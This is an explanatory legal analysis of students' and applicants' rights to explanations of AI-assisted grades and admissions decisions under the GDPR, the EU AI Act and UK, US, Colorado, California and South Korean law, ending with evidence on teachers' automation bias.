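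If Article 22 applies, the college needs one of the three exceptions. A public college would usually need a law that authorizes automated grading. It could ask for explicit consent, but consent has to be freely given, and a student who needs the grade can hardly refuse. A private college could argue that automation is necessary for its contract with the student, but that is hard to maintain when teachers have always marked essays. Without an exception the grade is unlawful, and the student has a strong case for having a person mark the essay, regardless of how the software produced the grade.

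If an exception permits the automated decision, the student can ask for human intervention and an explanation. An accurate account of the procedure should include the criteria the software applied, and the student might then notice that those criteria came from last year's rubric.

If Article 22 does not apply, the student can still get a copy of their personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam, the CJEU held that personal data include a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments, but not the exam questions. A rubric that is the same for everyone is probably not personal data either. The software's proposed grade probably is personal data, since the judges in *Dun & Bradstreet* treated a credit profile as data that CK had a right to access.

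The student would therefore learn that the software had proposed 52 and the teacher had confirmed it, but the college would not have to explain why. The mistake could still come to light if the software stored a separate mark for each criterion. The student could ask for those marks too, and might find one for something this year's rubric doesn't mention.

The student could argue that the duty to provide information about the logic extends beyond decisions covered by Article 22, because Article 15 requires it "at least in those cases", which sounds like a minimum. But neither SCHUFA nor Dun & Bradstreet extends the duty that far. Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly addresses this gap, since it covers some decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output.

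### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" package to simplify EU digital law. The proposal on the AI Act had been through negotiations by June 2026. The second proposal, which would amend the GDPR and other data laws, is not yet law.

The Commission's version of Article 22 would no longer mention a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but would still permit them only in the same three cases as now. This would change little by itself, because the CJEU already treats Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. The more important change is that an organization could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, warns that this could make automated decisions easier to justify.

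For the private college, the change would remove the objection that teachers can mark essays themselves. Students would keep the right to human intervention and to contest the grade. The change would make little difference to public schools that rely on legislation instead of contracts.

National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have changed position on whether to amend Article 22. EDRi welcomed an early Council draft that dropped the changes. The June draft, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), brought them back in a milder form. It kept the wording about a person's right but allowed automation even where a human could make the decision. Governments kept negotiating for another four months, so the June draft is only a guide to their final position.

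A proposed change to Article 12 could affect more students, because it concerns every request for personal data. The Commission wants to let controllers refuse a request, or charge for it, if people abuse the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A college might accuse a student of such abuse for requesting the software's proposed grade to use in an appeal. The student would have a good answer if Article 22 applied, since the CJEU has held that the explanation exists mainly to help people contest decisions, but a weaker one if a teacher had made the decision.

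The Council of the EU's June draft would instead require evidence of an "abusive intention", but its examples include requests meant to harm a judicial procedure. EDRi wants the law to state that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad or meant to check whether the processing was lawful. People already use access requests in disputes beyond privacy. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of reports by the German news site netzpolitik.org, mentions Uber drivers who used them to defend their rights as workers.

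The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before the two sides can negotiate, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Rudl expects the Parliament's position in February 2027, after the end-of-2026 deadline that EU leaders had urged. Until the two sides agree and the new law takes effect, Article 22 applies in its original wording.

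## What the EU AI Act requires of educational systems

Under the GDPR, a student is entitled to an explanation only if software in effect made the decision. The rules in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that works much like product safety law, depend instead on what the software is for. Exam-grading software falls under the strictest rules short of a ban, even if a teacher confirms every grade. The Act divides duties between the "provider", which develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it. The provider is usually a software company, and the deployer is usually a school.

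Most of these rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### Four high-risk uses and one ban

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system "high-risk". Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, set out the four that concern education:

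- deciding who gets into an educational institution, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to access
- monitoring students during tests and detecting prohibited behaviour

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI that infers people's emotions in schools, universities and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Exam-monitoring software that flags a candidate for looking away from the screen is high-risk, but it would be illegal if it also inferred from the webcam that the candidate was nervous.

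### Where the European Commission draws the line

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The consultation closed in late July. In *AI Act*, a law firm's review of the year's changes, Kowalski (2026) expected the final version by the end of the year. As of early December, it does not appear to have come out. The Commission acknowledges that even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

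The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives examples for each use, including some that the Act covers but exempts:

| Use | High-risk | Not covered | Covered but exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Software that evaluates applications | A chatbot that answers questions about entry requirements | A tool that sorts applications into categories and flags duplicates |
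| Evaluation | A grader that proposes marks counting towards a final evaluation | A pronunciation tool whose feedback only the student uses | A calculator that averages marks for the teacher |
| Level of education | A placement tool that recommends a beginner or advanced class | Course suggestions for a student's own use | A tool that drafts questions for an educator to ask |
| Exam monitoring | Software that tracks faces, keystrokes and screens | A plagiarism checker for homework | An identity check |

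Whether an educational system is high-risk often depends on who uses its output. A learning assistant that writes reports on a student's progress is high-risk if the teacher uses them to help decide final grades. Similar feedback falls outside the Act's list of high-risk uses if it only helps the student practise.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider has defined, which leaves a gap if a teacher starts grading students with a practice tool. Article 25 closes this gap by making a deployer that turns a system to a high-risk use its new provider, with all of a provider's legal duties. A school could take on these duties without noticing. The original company must then cooperate with the new provider, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

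None of the Commission's education examples is an early warning system. The invented early warning formula might count as evaluating learning outcomes to steer learning, because it uses quiz averages and the school relies on its score to decide whom to help. But the formula predicts a result that doesn't exist yet. The Commission leaves out a learning companion for students with dyslexia or ADHD because its purpose is not to determine grades or assess learning, even though its output informs teaching.

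If the school used the score to place students in a lower-level course, the system would probably be high-risk under the third use. If the school used it only to offer them help, it is unclear whether the system would be high-risk, because the guidelines omit this case although they are meant to settle such questions.

### Exemption by self-assessment

Article 6(3) exempts a system that has one of the four uses but poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must also do one of these things:

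- perform a narrow procedural task, such as averaging marks
- improve the result of finished human work, such as checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording
- detect patterns in past decisions, such as an instructor who suddenly marks one group lower, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the finding
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing and translating application documents

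The provider decides whether its system qualifies for an exemption. It must document its reasoning before it sells the system, and national authorities can ask to see this assessment. It must also register the system in an EU database, but the July 2026 amendments removed the requirement to summarize its reasons there. A parent who looks up a tool can see which exemption the provider claimed but not its reasons for claiming it.

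The law firm Cuatrecasas points out that a system that profiles people is always high-risk, so it can't use the exemption. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as performance, reliability or behaviour. The rule makes sense because the exempt tasks are supposed to leave the assessment of the person to someone else. The Commission even counts it as profiling when software assigns children to schools by home address and family circumstances.

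By that standard, one of the Commission's exemptions looks wrong. In its example, a proctor suspects a student of cheating in an online test and uses an AI system to confirm or deny it. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and flags them as consistent with cheating. The Commission exempts this use as an improvement to completed human work. But evaluating one student's behaviour for signs of cheating is hard to distinguish from profiling, and the proctor's work is hardly complete while she is waiting for the system's result.

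Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's classification either. The European Commission reasons that classification depends only on a system's intended purpose, and that a grading system's purpose is still grading when a teacher approves the result. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if oversight took a system out of that category, every provider that complied would be exempt from the other high-risk requirements.

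Human involvement matters only as evidence of what the system does. A tool that checks a finished exam paper may be exempt because a teacher has already written the paper. Cuatrecasas notes that a tool that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation does not count as preparatory. A company can't gain an exemption by splitting a grader into modules that would each be exempt, because the Commission assesses the modules as one system if their combination influences key aspects of a decision.

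### Who owes what to whom

The Act's main duties on information and oversight fall on different parties:

| Article | Who has the duty | Who receives the benefit | What the duty involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Output the deployer can interpret, and instructions on accuracy, limits and risks |
| 14 | Provider | People who oversee the system | A design that lets them understand, override and stop it |
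| 26 | Deployer | Mainly students | Competent oversight, records, and notice that the system is in use |
| 27 | Public bodies and private providers of public services | The supervising authority, and indirectly students | An assessment of the risks to fundamental rights before first use |
| 86 | Deployer | The person affected by a decision | An explanation on request |

Article 13 requires the provider of an essay grader to tell a college how accurate the grader is and in which foreseeable circumstances it may cause harm. Where appropriate, the provider must also report how the grader performs for particular groups of students. A college could use this information to decide, for example, that the grader is good enough for history essays but not for philosophy essays.

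Article 14 requires a design that helps overseers recognize "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and lets them disregard or reverse that output. Under Article 26, a college using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A teacher who has ten minutes to approve 200 grades may have the authority but lacks the support. The general duty to train staff is weaker. Since July 2026, Article 4 has required providers and deployers only to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level.

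The college must also tell students that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that this duty is broader than the right to an explanation, because it covers any decision about a person, even if the software only assisted. Without this notice, many people would not know that there was anything to ask about. Wendehorst and Dorffner also propose a rule that is not in the Act. If a student merely suspects that a college used AI, they think the college should have to give some account of how it reached the decision, provided there are objective signs that it used AI. These could include how common such software is in the sector.

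The Article 27 assessment covers how the institution will use the system, whom it may harm, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The institution sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but does not have to send them to students. The July 2026 amendments let the institution reuse parts of any impact assessment it has already made under the GDPR. An equality body that suspects discrimination can obtain documents it needs for its work through the market surveillance authority.

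In Bovens's terms, that authority is a forum because it can question a provider or a school and impose consequences. Students have less power. They can complain to the authority, but Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt that this right counts as a legal remedy.

### Why Articles 13 and 86 ask for different things

No article of the Act requires a high-risk system to be explainable. Article 13 comes closest. It requires the instructions for use to describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but a provider whose grading system lacks this ability has nothing to describe.

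Article 13 covers the information a deployer needs before and while using a system. A school using an early warning system might need to know that a score of 0.80 means an estimated 80% chance of failing, that most of the students the system flags will pass, and that it works poorly for students who changed schools mid-year. With this information, the school could interpret the scores sensibly and still not know why a particular student got 0.80.

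Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can afterwards ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Because the decision is the school's or college's, a narrow reading would let a college reply that the software proposed a mark of 52, and that a teacher read the essay and agreed because the argument lacked evidence. That reply would explain the decision but not how the model arrived at 52.

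There is a good argument for a broader reading. Recital 171, the introductory passage on Article 86, requires the explanation to give people a basis for exercising their rights. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU relied on a similar purpose when interpreting the GDPR's right to an explanation. If a teacher approved the 52 without reading the essay, the only substantive elements of the decision are those the software used, so the college can't explain the decision without them.

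The two readings are compatible if the required content of the explanation depends on how the grade was decided. If a teacher formed her own judgement, her reasons are the main elements. The college has to explain the output if she adopted it, and a comment that the language model wrote after choosing the grade does not meet that requirement.

But the college can explain the output only if the provider has made that possible. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, says the information a deployer needs for its explanations comes from the provider's instructions. Article 13 doesn't guarantee that the instructions will include it. The article requires that the deployer be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A provider could arguably meet that requirement with accurate performance figures and a clear description of the marking scale, and the college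 would still have no reasons to give a student for a particular grade. Until a court or the final standards connect Article 13 to Article 86, a college would be wise to demand those reasons in its contract.

### The delay, and whether Article 86 applies yet

The new dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. Its stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU has only bought itself time. For education, the main dates are now these:

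| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on emotion recognition and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, for example in a tutoring chatbot, unless it is obvious |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk classification and Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27 for the four uses in education |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

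This table omits Article 86 because its position is unclear. The AI Omnibus's delay to the high-risk rules covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its start date remains 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* shows. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's guide, likewise gives the new high-risk dates for the requirements in those three sections.

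A student's demand for an explanation would probably still fail today. Article 86 covers only decisions based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the Article 6 rules that classify a listed system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Wendehorst and Dorffner, writing before the delay, reasoned similarly that a system that Article 6(3) exempts from the high-risk category can't trigger Article 86. The student could answer that Annex III already lists exam grading, and that legislators who were rewriting the whole timetable could easily have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

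Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, under which the Act applies to "operators" of older high-risk systems only if the systems undergo significant design changes after the high-risk rules start. Operators include deployers, and every grader now in use in the EU will be an older system by December 2027. On this wording, Article 86 does not bind the colleges that use these graders. The exception covers the whole Act apart from the bans in Article 5. That weakens an objection the student could raise, that the grace period exists to spare companies from redesigning and recertifying products, neither of which is necessary to explain a grade.

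Article 86 is therefore in force but probably has no practical effect in education before 2 December 2027. A court could still decide otherwise, because the AI Omnibus does not settle the question. Kowalski's review of the postponement doesn't discuss it. Even a student who won in court would face practical problems, because colleges don't yet have to tell students that they use such systems, and providers don't yet have to give colleges the information Article 13 requires.

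The wait could be much longer for older systems, because the grace period covers a whole type and model of system once a provider has lawfully sold or put into service a single unit. A company that sells one copy of a new grader in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to private colleges for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities, which presumably include state schools, must comply by August 2030. A student at a private college might never gain the right if the grader stayed the same. But suppliers often replace the language model inside such products, which may well count as a significant change and end the grace period.

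### The confirmed essay grade under both laws

Suppose the Act applies in full to the college whose software gave 52 to an essay that deserved 68, because someone had loaded last year's rubric, and whose teacher confirmed the grade. The grader is high-risk if its purpose is to propose marks that count towards a final evaluation. The student's right to an explanation would then compare with the GDPR's as follows:

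| What happened | Explanation under the GDPR? | Explanation under Article 86? |
|---|---|---|
| The software set a final grade alone | Yes | Only for anything the GDPR leaves out |
| The teacher approved final grades without reading the essays | Almost certainly | Yes, to the extent that the GDPR doesn't provide one |
| The teacher read the essays but nearly always kept the software's grade | Unsettled | Probably |
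| The teacher marked the essay herself and used the software as a check | No | Probably only if the check influenced her grade |
| The essay was for practice only | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |

Article 86 does not apply in the first two cases because it applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It matters most in the third case, where the GDPR is unclear. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that Article 86 must cover more than the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, since otherwise it would add nothing. In their view, it covers any use of an AI system that is by its nature capable of materially influencing the decision.

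Wendehorst is not neutral here, because the legislators added Article 86 at least indirectly in response to proposals in her earlier report. Her argument is still strong, but recital 171 weighs against it by describing decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. If the teacher really formed her own view, a college could say that the decision was mainly hers. That would be hard to maintain for this essay, because she read it and did not correct a 16-point error, which suggests that the software influenced her.

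In the fourth case, the college can't avoid Article 86 by claiming that it used the grader for a minor task that Article 6(3) exempts. Wendehorst and Dorffner say only the provider can make that argument, because otherwise any deployer could defeat a request for an explanation by describing its own use as minor. The student would still have to show that the grade was based on the software's output.

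When a person makes the decision, the GDPR gives the student only a copy of their data. An explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act should also include the criteria behind the grade, which could expose the old rubric.

However, the AI Act gives the student no right to contest the grade or have a person reconsider it. The GDPR provides both rights for some solely automated decisions. It also prohibits automated grading in principle when the grade has significant effects, which the Act does not. The student would have to take the explanation to the college's own appeals panel. If the college refused to explain, any penalty would depend largely on national law. The student could perhaps claim damages, but Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that the loss would mainly be a reduced chance of challenging the grade successfully.

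Article 26 might help this student more than Article 86. It requires the college to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the logs record which rubric the software used, the college can find the mistake without waiting for a complaint and correct the grade of every student whose essay the software graded that day.

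## Duties to explain in other legal systems

Under EU law, a student's right to an explanation depends on what the software is for and how much of the decision it made. In other countries, it can also depend on whether the college makes a profit or whether the student has already enrolled.

Suppose a university uses software to rank 5,000 applicants. Each applicant's score is 0.6 times their school grades plus 0.4 times their admissions test result, both out of 100. Staff read only the applications that score at least 75. An applicant with 60 for her grades and 70 on the test scores 64, so the university rejects her without anyone reading her application.

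### What is in force in December 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles don't cover decisions made before that date. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, began consulting on guidance about the new articles in March.

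In the United States, the main federal law on student records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA). It lets families inspect and challenge these records, but Congress passed it long before schools used machine learning, and it has no rules on automated decisions.

California and Colorado do have such rules, but the duties start on 1 January 2027. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) took effect in January 2026 and gave businesses a year to comply with the part on automated decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May, replaces the state's 2024 AI Act and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. At the time of signing, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a pending legal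 challenge by Elon Musk's x.AI could delay the law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and also covers foreign companies, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). But the US International Trade Administration reports that the Korean ministry in charge is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except for serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations.

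An applicant rejected this month would therefore get little from four of these five laws. California's and Colorado's duties have not begun, South Korea is barely enforcing its Act, and FERPA doesn't protect applicants. Once all five apply in full, her position would be this:

| Law | Does it cover her rejection? | Who must answer her | What she learns | What she can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
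| UK GDPR | Yes, because nobody read her application | The university | Information about the decision and the logic behind it | Have a person reconsider it, contest it, complain |
| FERPA | No, because she never attended | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing under this law |
| California's regulations | Only if the university is a for-profit business | The university, with its supplier's help | On request, how the software processed her data and how the university used the result | Complain to the agency, and appeal only if the university offers it |
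| Colorado's Act | Yes | The university, using its supplier's information | Within 30 days, the software's role, and under draft rules also the main reasons and her score | Correct her data and ask for human review |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Unclear | Mainly the supplier | The main criteria, as far as technically possible | Report a breach to the ministry |

### Whether anyone read her application

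The UK's new articles cover significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. California's regulations have a similar test and define what counts as human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If an admissions officer met these conditions when rejecting our applicant, neither law's special rules on automated decisions would apply, even if the officer rarely departed from the ranking.

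Under Colorado's Act, a university can't avoid the duty to explain by adding a reviewer, because the Act covers software that "materially influences" a decision about access to education. Software does this when its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people.

The university might avoid the duty to explain by using a different tool, because the Act excludes software used only to summarize or organize information for human review. A language model that condensed each application to 100 words could ruin an applicant's chances by leaving out her best work. The university probably still wouldn't have to explain the decision to her, as long as the model didn't score, rank or recommend anyone.

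According to the law firm Littler, the UK's remaining restriction covers significant decisions based entirely or partly on special category data, such as health or ethnicity, unless certain conditions are met. Our applicant's ranking used only grades and a test, so the university could automate it without relying on one of the three exceptions in the EU's version. If the software had also used a disability she mentioned in her application, the university would have had to meet the stricter conditions.

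### Universities and applicants the laws leave out

California's regulations cover significant decisions about admission, degrees, diplomas, suspension and expulsion. But they bind only businesses, which excludes government bodies and many non-profits. The University of California is public and Stanford is a non-profit, so an applicant to either probably could not use the regulations. An applicant to a for-profit college could, if the college is large enough or handles enough personal data to come under the state's privacy law.

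FERPA's coverage is almost the opposite. It applies to schools and universities that receive federal education funding, including nearly all public ones, but its definition of a student excludes anyone who has not attended the institution. An admitted applicant could enrol and then ask to see the score in her admissions file, if the university had kept it, but a rejected applicant has no such right.

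FERPA can be quite useful to students who are already enrolled. Suppose a school's early warning system gives a pupil a risk score of 0.80 and the school keeps the score in the pupil's file. The parents can inspect it within 45 days of asking, and FERPA's regulations require the school to respond to reasonable requests to explain and interpret its records. The school would have to explain what 0.80 means, but it is less clear that it would have to find out how the company's software arrived at the number. If the file wrongly lists five missed assignments, the parents can ask for a correction and, if the school refuses, a hearing. They can't use the hearing to argue that the software gives missed assignments too much weight, because the procedure is for correcting inaccurate records, not for disputing a school's judgement.

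Colorado's Act protects anyone whose access to an opportunity in the state is being decided, which clearly includes applicants. It also mentions school districts' complaint procedures, so the legislators evidently expected it to cover public schools. But an institution subject to FERPA doesn't need a separate process for notices, corrections or human review if it already has one that complies with FERPA, and this concession could cause trouble.

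The concession is better read as letting a university choose the channel for its notice and disclosures while keeping the duty to provide them. The Act says such institutions satisfy the duty "by providing notice and disclosures" through their FERPA channels, and a university that gives an applicant nothing has not done that. A university could still argue that the concession makes its FERPA procedures enough, even though applicants can't use them. The clause on human review is harder to apply to rejected applicants, because it refers to requests from parents, guardians and "eligible" students, and they are none of these.

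In South Korea, the strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists student assessment in early childhood, elementary and secondary education in this category, but that item does not mention universities. A university applicant's best argument that the definition covers admissions is that it also includes evaluations that affect people's rights or obligations. Littler says this covers employment decisions, and admission to a university matters about as much as a job. However, legislators who named the other three levels of education may well have left out universities on purpose.

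### What the university has to tell her

Colorado's Act does not itself require the university to give reasons for its decision. The university must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language and explain the applicant's rights. It must also tell her how to request the software's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of data the software used. A letter stating that "software ranked your application and we considered only the highest-ranked applicants" might satisfy the duty to describe the decision and the software's role.

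The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the university to state the principal reasons for its decision specifically, and gives "internal standards or policies" as an example of an answer that is too vague. If a score was among the reasons, the university would have to disclose it and the data behind it, along with any inferences, such as a guess about the applicant's socioeconomic status from her address. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* listed a revised draft for September and a hearing for 26 October, so the final wording may differ. The Act requires final rules by 1 January 2027.

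Under the August draft, the university could write that it rejected the applicant because she scored 64 out of 100, based on her school grades and admissions test. That is much better than the first letter, but it doesn't tell her which of the two mattered more. The answer depends on the comparison, as it does for any feature attribution:

| Compared with | Grades | Test | Score | Effect of her grades | Effect of her test |
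|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | 70 | 60 | 66 | −6 | +4 |
| An applicant who just reached 75 | 65 | 90 | 75 | −3 | −8 |

Her grades are the main reason in the first comparison, and her test result is the main reason in the second. The difference hardly matters with two inputs, since the university can name both. With 30 inputs, it would have to select a few, and the draft requires it to give principal reasons without specifying whom to compare her with. The second comparison is more useful to someone who wants to know why she missed the cut-off.

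California's regulations focus on the software's logic. If a person asks, a for-profit university must give them enough information to understand how the software used their data to produce its output. The regulations give the parameters and the person's own score as examples of what this "may include." The university must also explain the outcome and how it used the software's output to reach it. This explanation may include whether anything else played a part, but that too is only an example. California and Colorado both let institutions withhold trade secrets, although Colorado's Act requires the university to tell the person when it does so. Unlike the GDPR, neither state's rules require a disputed trade secret to go to an authority or court.

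The UK's Article 22C requires the university to give her information about the decision, and she can still ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", the phrase the CJEU interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. British courts may take CJEU judgments made since the end of 2020 into account, but they don't have to follow them. The same phrase could therefore entitle her to less in Manchester than in Vienna until a British court or the ICO's final guidance settles the matter.

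South Korea's AI Act states as a principle that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind an AI system's result. For high-impact systems, it requires companies to prepare ways of explaining the result, those criteria and the training data, as far as technically possible. That limit could let the supplier of an opaque model explain very little. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* reports that companies must also notify "users" in advance, but the Act treats users separately from the people a system affects. If a university is the user, the notice may never reach its applicants. South Korea's privacy law might help applicants more, because it lets people request an explanation of a fully automated decision.

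### What she can do with the answer

Under California's regulations, the applicant could get a good explanation but no appeal. The regulations normally let people opt out of automated decisions unless the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. A university can also refuse the opt-out, without offering an appeal, if it uses the software only to assess how well applicants would do in the programme, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A ranking based on grades and a test could qualify, but not one that also predicted who would accept an offer, because that prediction doesn't assess how well she would do on the course.

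Without the draft rules, Colorado's Act could let the applicant appeal without giving her reasons. She can ask for a review by a trained person who considers the primary evidence, such as her application, and doesn't simply default to the software's output. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the main factors behind the score, but the Act doesn't guarantee her the same information. If the software had recorded her test result as 70 instead of 98, she could have the data corrected. Her score would then be 75.2, and the university would presumably have to read her application. She couldn't demand that the score itself be corrected, because the Act exempts scores, predictions and opinions.

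The review is the more valuable of the two, since someone would finally read her application. But Colorado requires it only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a university that rejected 4,000 people might argue that it can't review every application. She couldn't sue under the Act, because only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the university 60 days to fix the problem.

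The UK's Article 22C lets the applicant put her case, obtain human intervention and contest the decision, without Colorado's exception for cost. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* reports that a new statutory system for handling data protection complaints began on 19 June 2026. These rights do not guarantee her a place, because a person who reads the application may agree with the software, and the university may have filled the course by then.

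### Whether the laws disagree in wording or in results

The laws use different words for what an explanation should contain, but one page could probably satisfy most of them. Our applicant's page would list her grades, test result and score, the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the cut-off of 75, and state that nobody read her application. A university willing to publish its formula could produce that page automatically for all 5,000 applicants.

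An applicant's right to an explanation of her software-generated score varies widely between jurisdictions and institutions. With the same software and the same score, she could demand most of that explanation from a for-profit college in California but not from the state's public university. In Colorado, she would be entitled to an account of the software's role even if an admissions officer had read her application. In the UK, she would lose the special protection for automated decisions if an officer had read it carefully. A shared definition of "explanation" would not remove these differences, because they come from rules about institutions, applicants and human reviewers.

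The UK's "meaningful human involvement" and California's three conditions may turn out to be equivalent, but a university checking whether five minutes of human review per application is enough would find California's wording more helpful.

### What a supplier would have to produce

A company that sold the ranking software in all these markets would need one set of documents for the institutions and a record of each decision.

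Colorado has the most detailed requirements for the documents. The supplier must describe the intended uses, known harmful uses, limitations and categories of training data, and give instructions for monitoring and human review. It must also report significant updates and keep its own records for at least three years. The draft rules would also require, where appropriate, instructions for working out the main factors behind a particular output. A college in California that refused to let applicants opt out would also want test results showing that the ranking predicts performance and doesn't discriminate. South Korea would require an account of how people oversee the system if it counts as high-impact.

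The record for each applicant should contain:

- the data the software used and where they came from
- the score, the rank and the version of the software
- any inferences about the applicant
- the main reasons, with the comparison that produced them
- what staff did with the result

The supplier can leave space for the last item, but the university has to fill it in, because only the university knows whether an officer read the application or merely approved a list.

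Colorado also limits how far the supplier can pass its legal risk to customers. If an applicant sues under the state's discrimination laws, the court divides fault between the supplier and the university, and a contract clause that makes one of them pay for the other's discrimination is generally void.

These records are easy to produce for a formula with two inputs, but they would be much harder to produce if a language model read the applications and chose the scores. Colorado's draft would require a supplier that built its product on another company's model to obtain that company's documentation, as far as reasonably possible, and make it available to customers who configure the product further. This documentation describes the model in general, so it can't show why one applicant scored 64. The supplier could instead have the model mark a few criteria separately and combine the marks with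 a fixed formula. The applicant would then know how much each criterion counted, but the university would still need a person to check whether the model had marked her essay fairly.

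## Where openness, accountability and legal duties conflict

A university that uses a language model to mark applicants' essays needs a person to check the marks. Under the EU's GDPR, that check can remove an applicant's right to an explanation. Other protections for students can undermine one another in a similar way.

### A teacher signs off the grade

Students want reasons for what the software did, and they also want a person to make the final decision. These demands conflict because, as Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck point out, a grade that software recommends and an educator confirms will generally fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, including the right to an explanation. The student loses little if the teacher really judged the essay, since the teacher can explain the grade. If the teacher mostly accepted the software's grade, the student loses the right to an explanation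 and gains almost no human scrutiny.

A marker's signature can also block an appeal, because the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews complaints against universities in England and Wales, can't consider matters of academic judgement. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that this protection applies only if an expert has looked at the work and formed a view. The adjudicator can examine who or what decided a mark, because that is a question of fact. In one case, an MBA student alleged that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, and the adjudicator found it reasonable to trust the marker's account over a detection tool. A marker's account would be weaker if they had started from a mark suggested by software.

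The signature adds less scrutiny if the teacher is prone to automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of this bias in tasks including AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

The best evidence on grading comes from an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of its five answers were correct. The mark was always wrong, because the work deserved either 8 or 2. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI had. Every teacher then gave their own mark.

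| Fair mark | Mark shown | Average error if a colleague gave the mark | Average error if an AI gave the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 2 | 5 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

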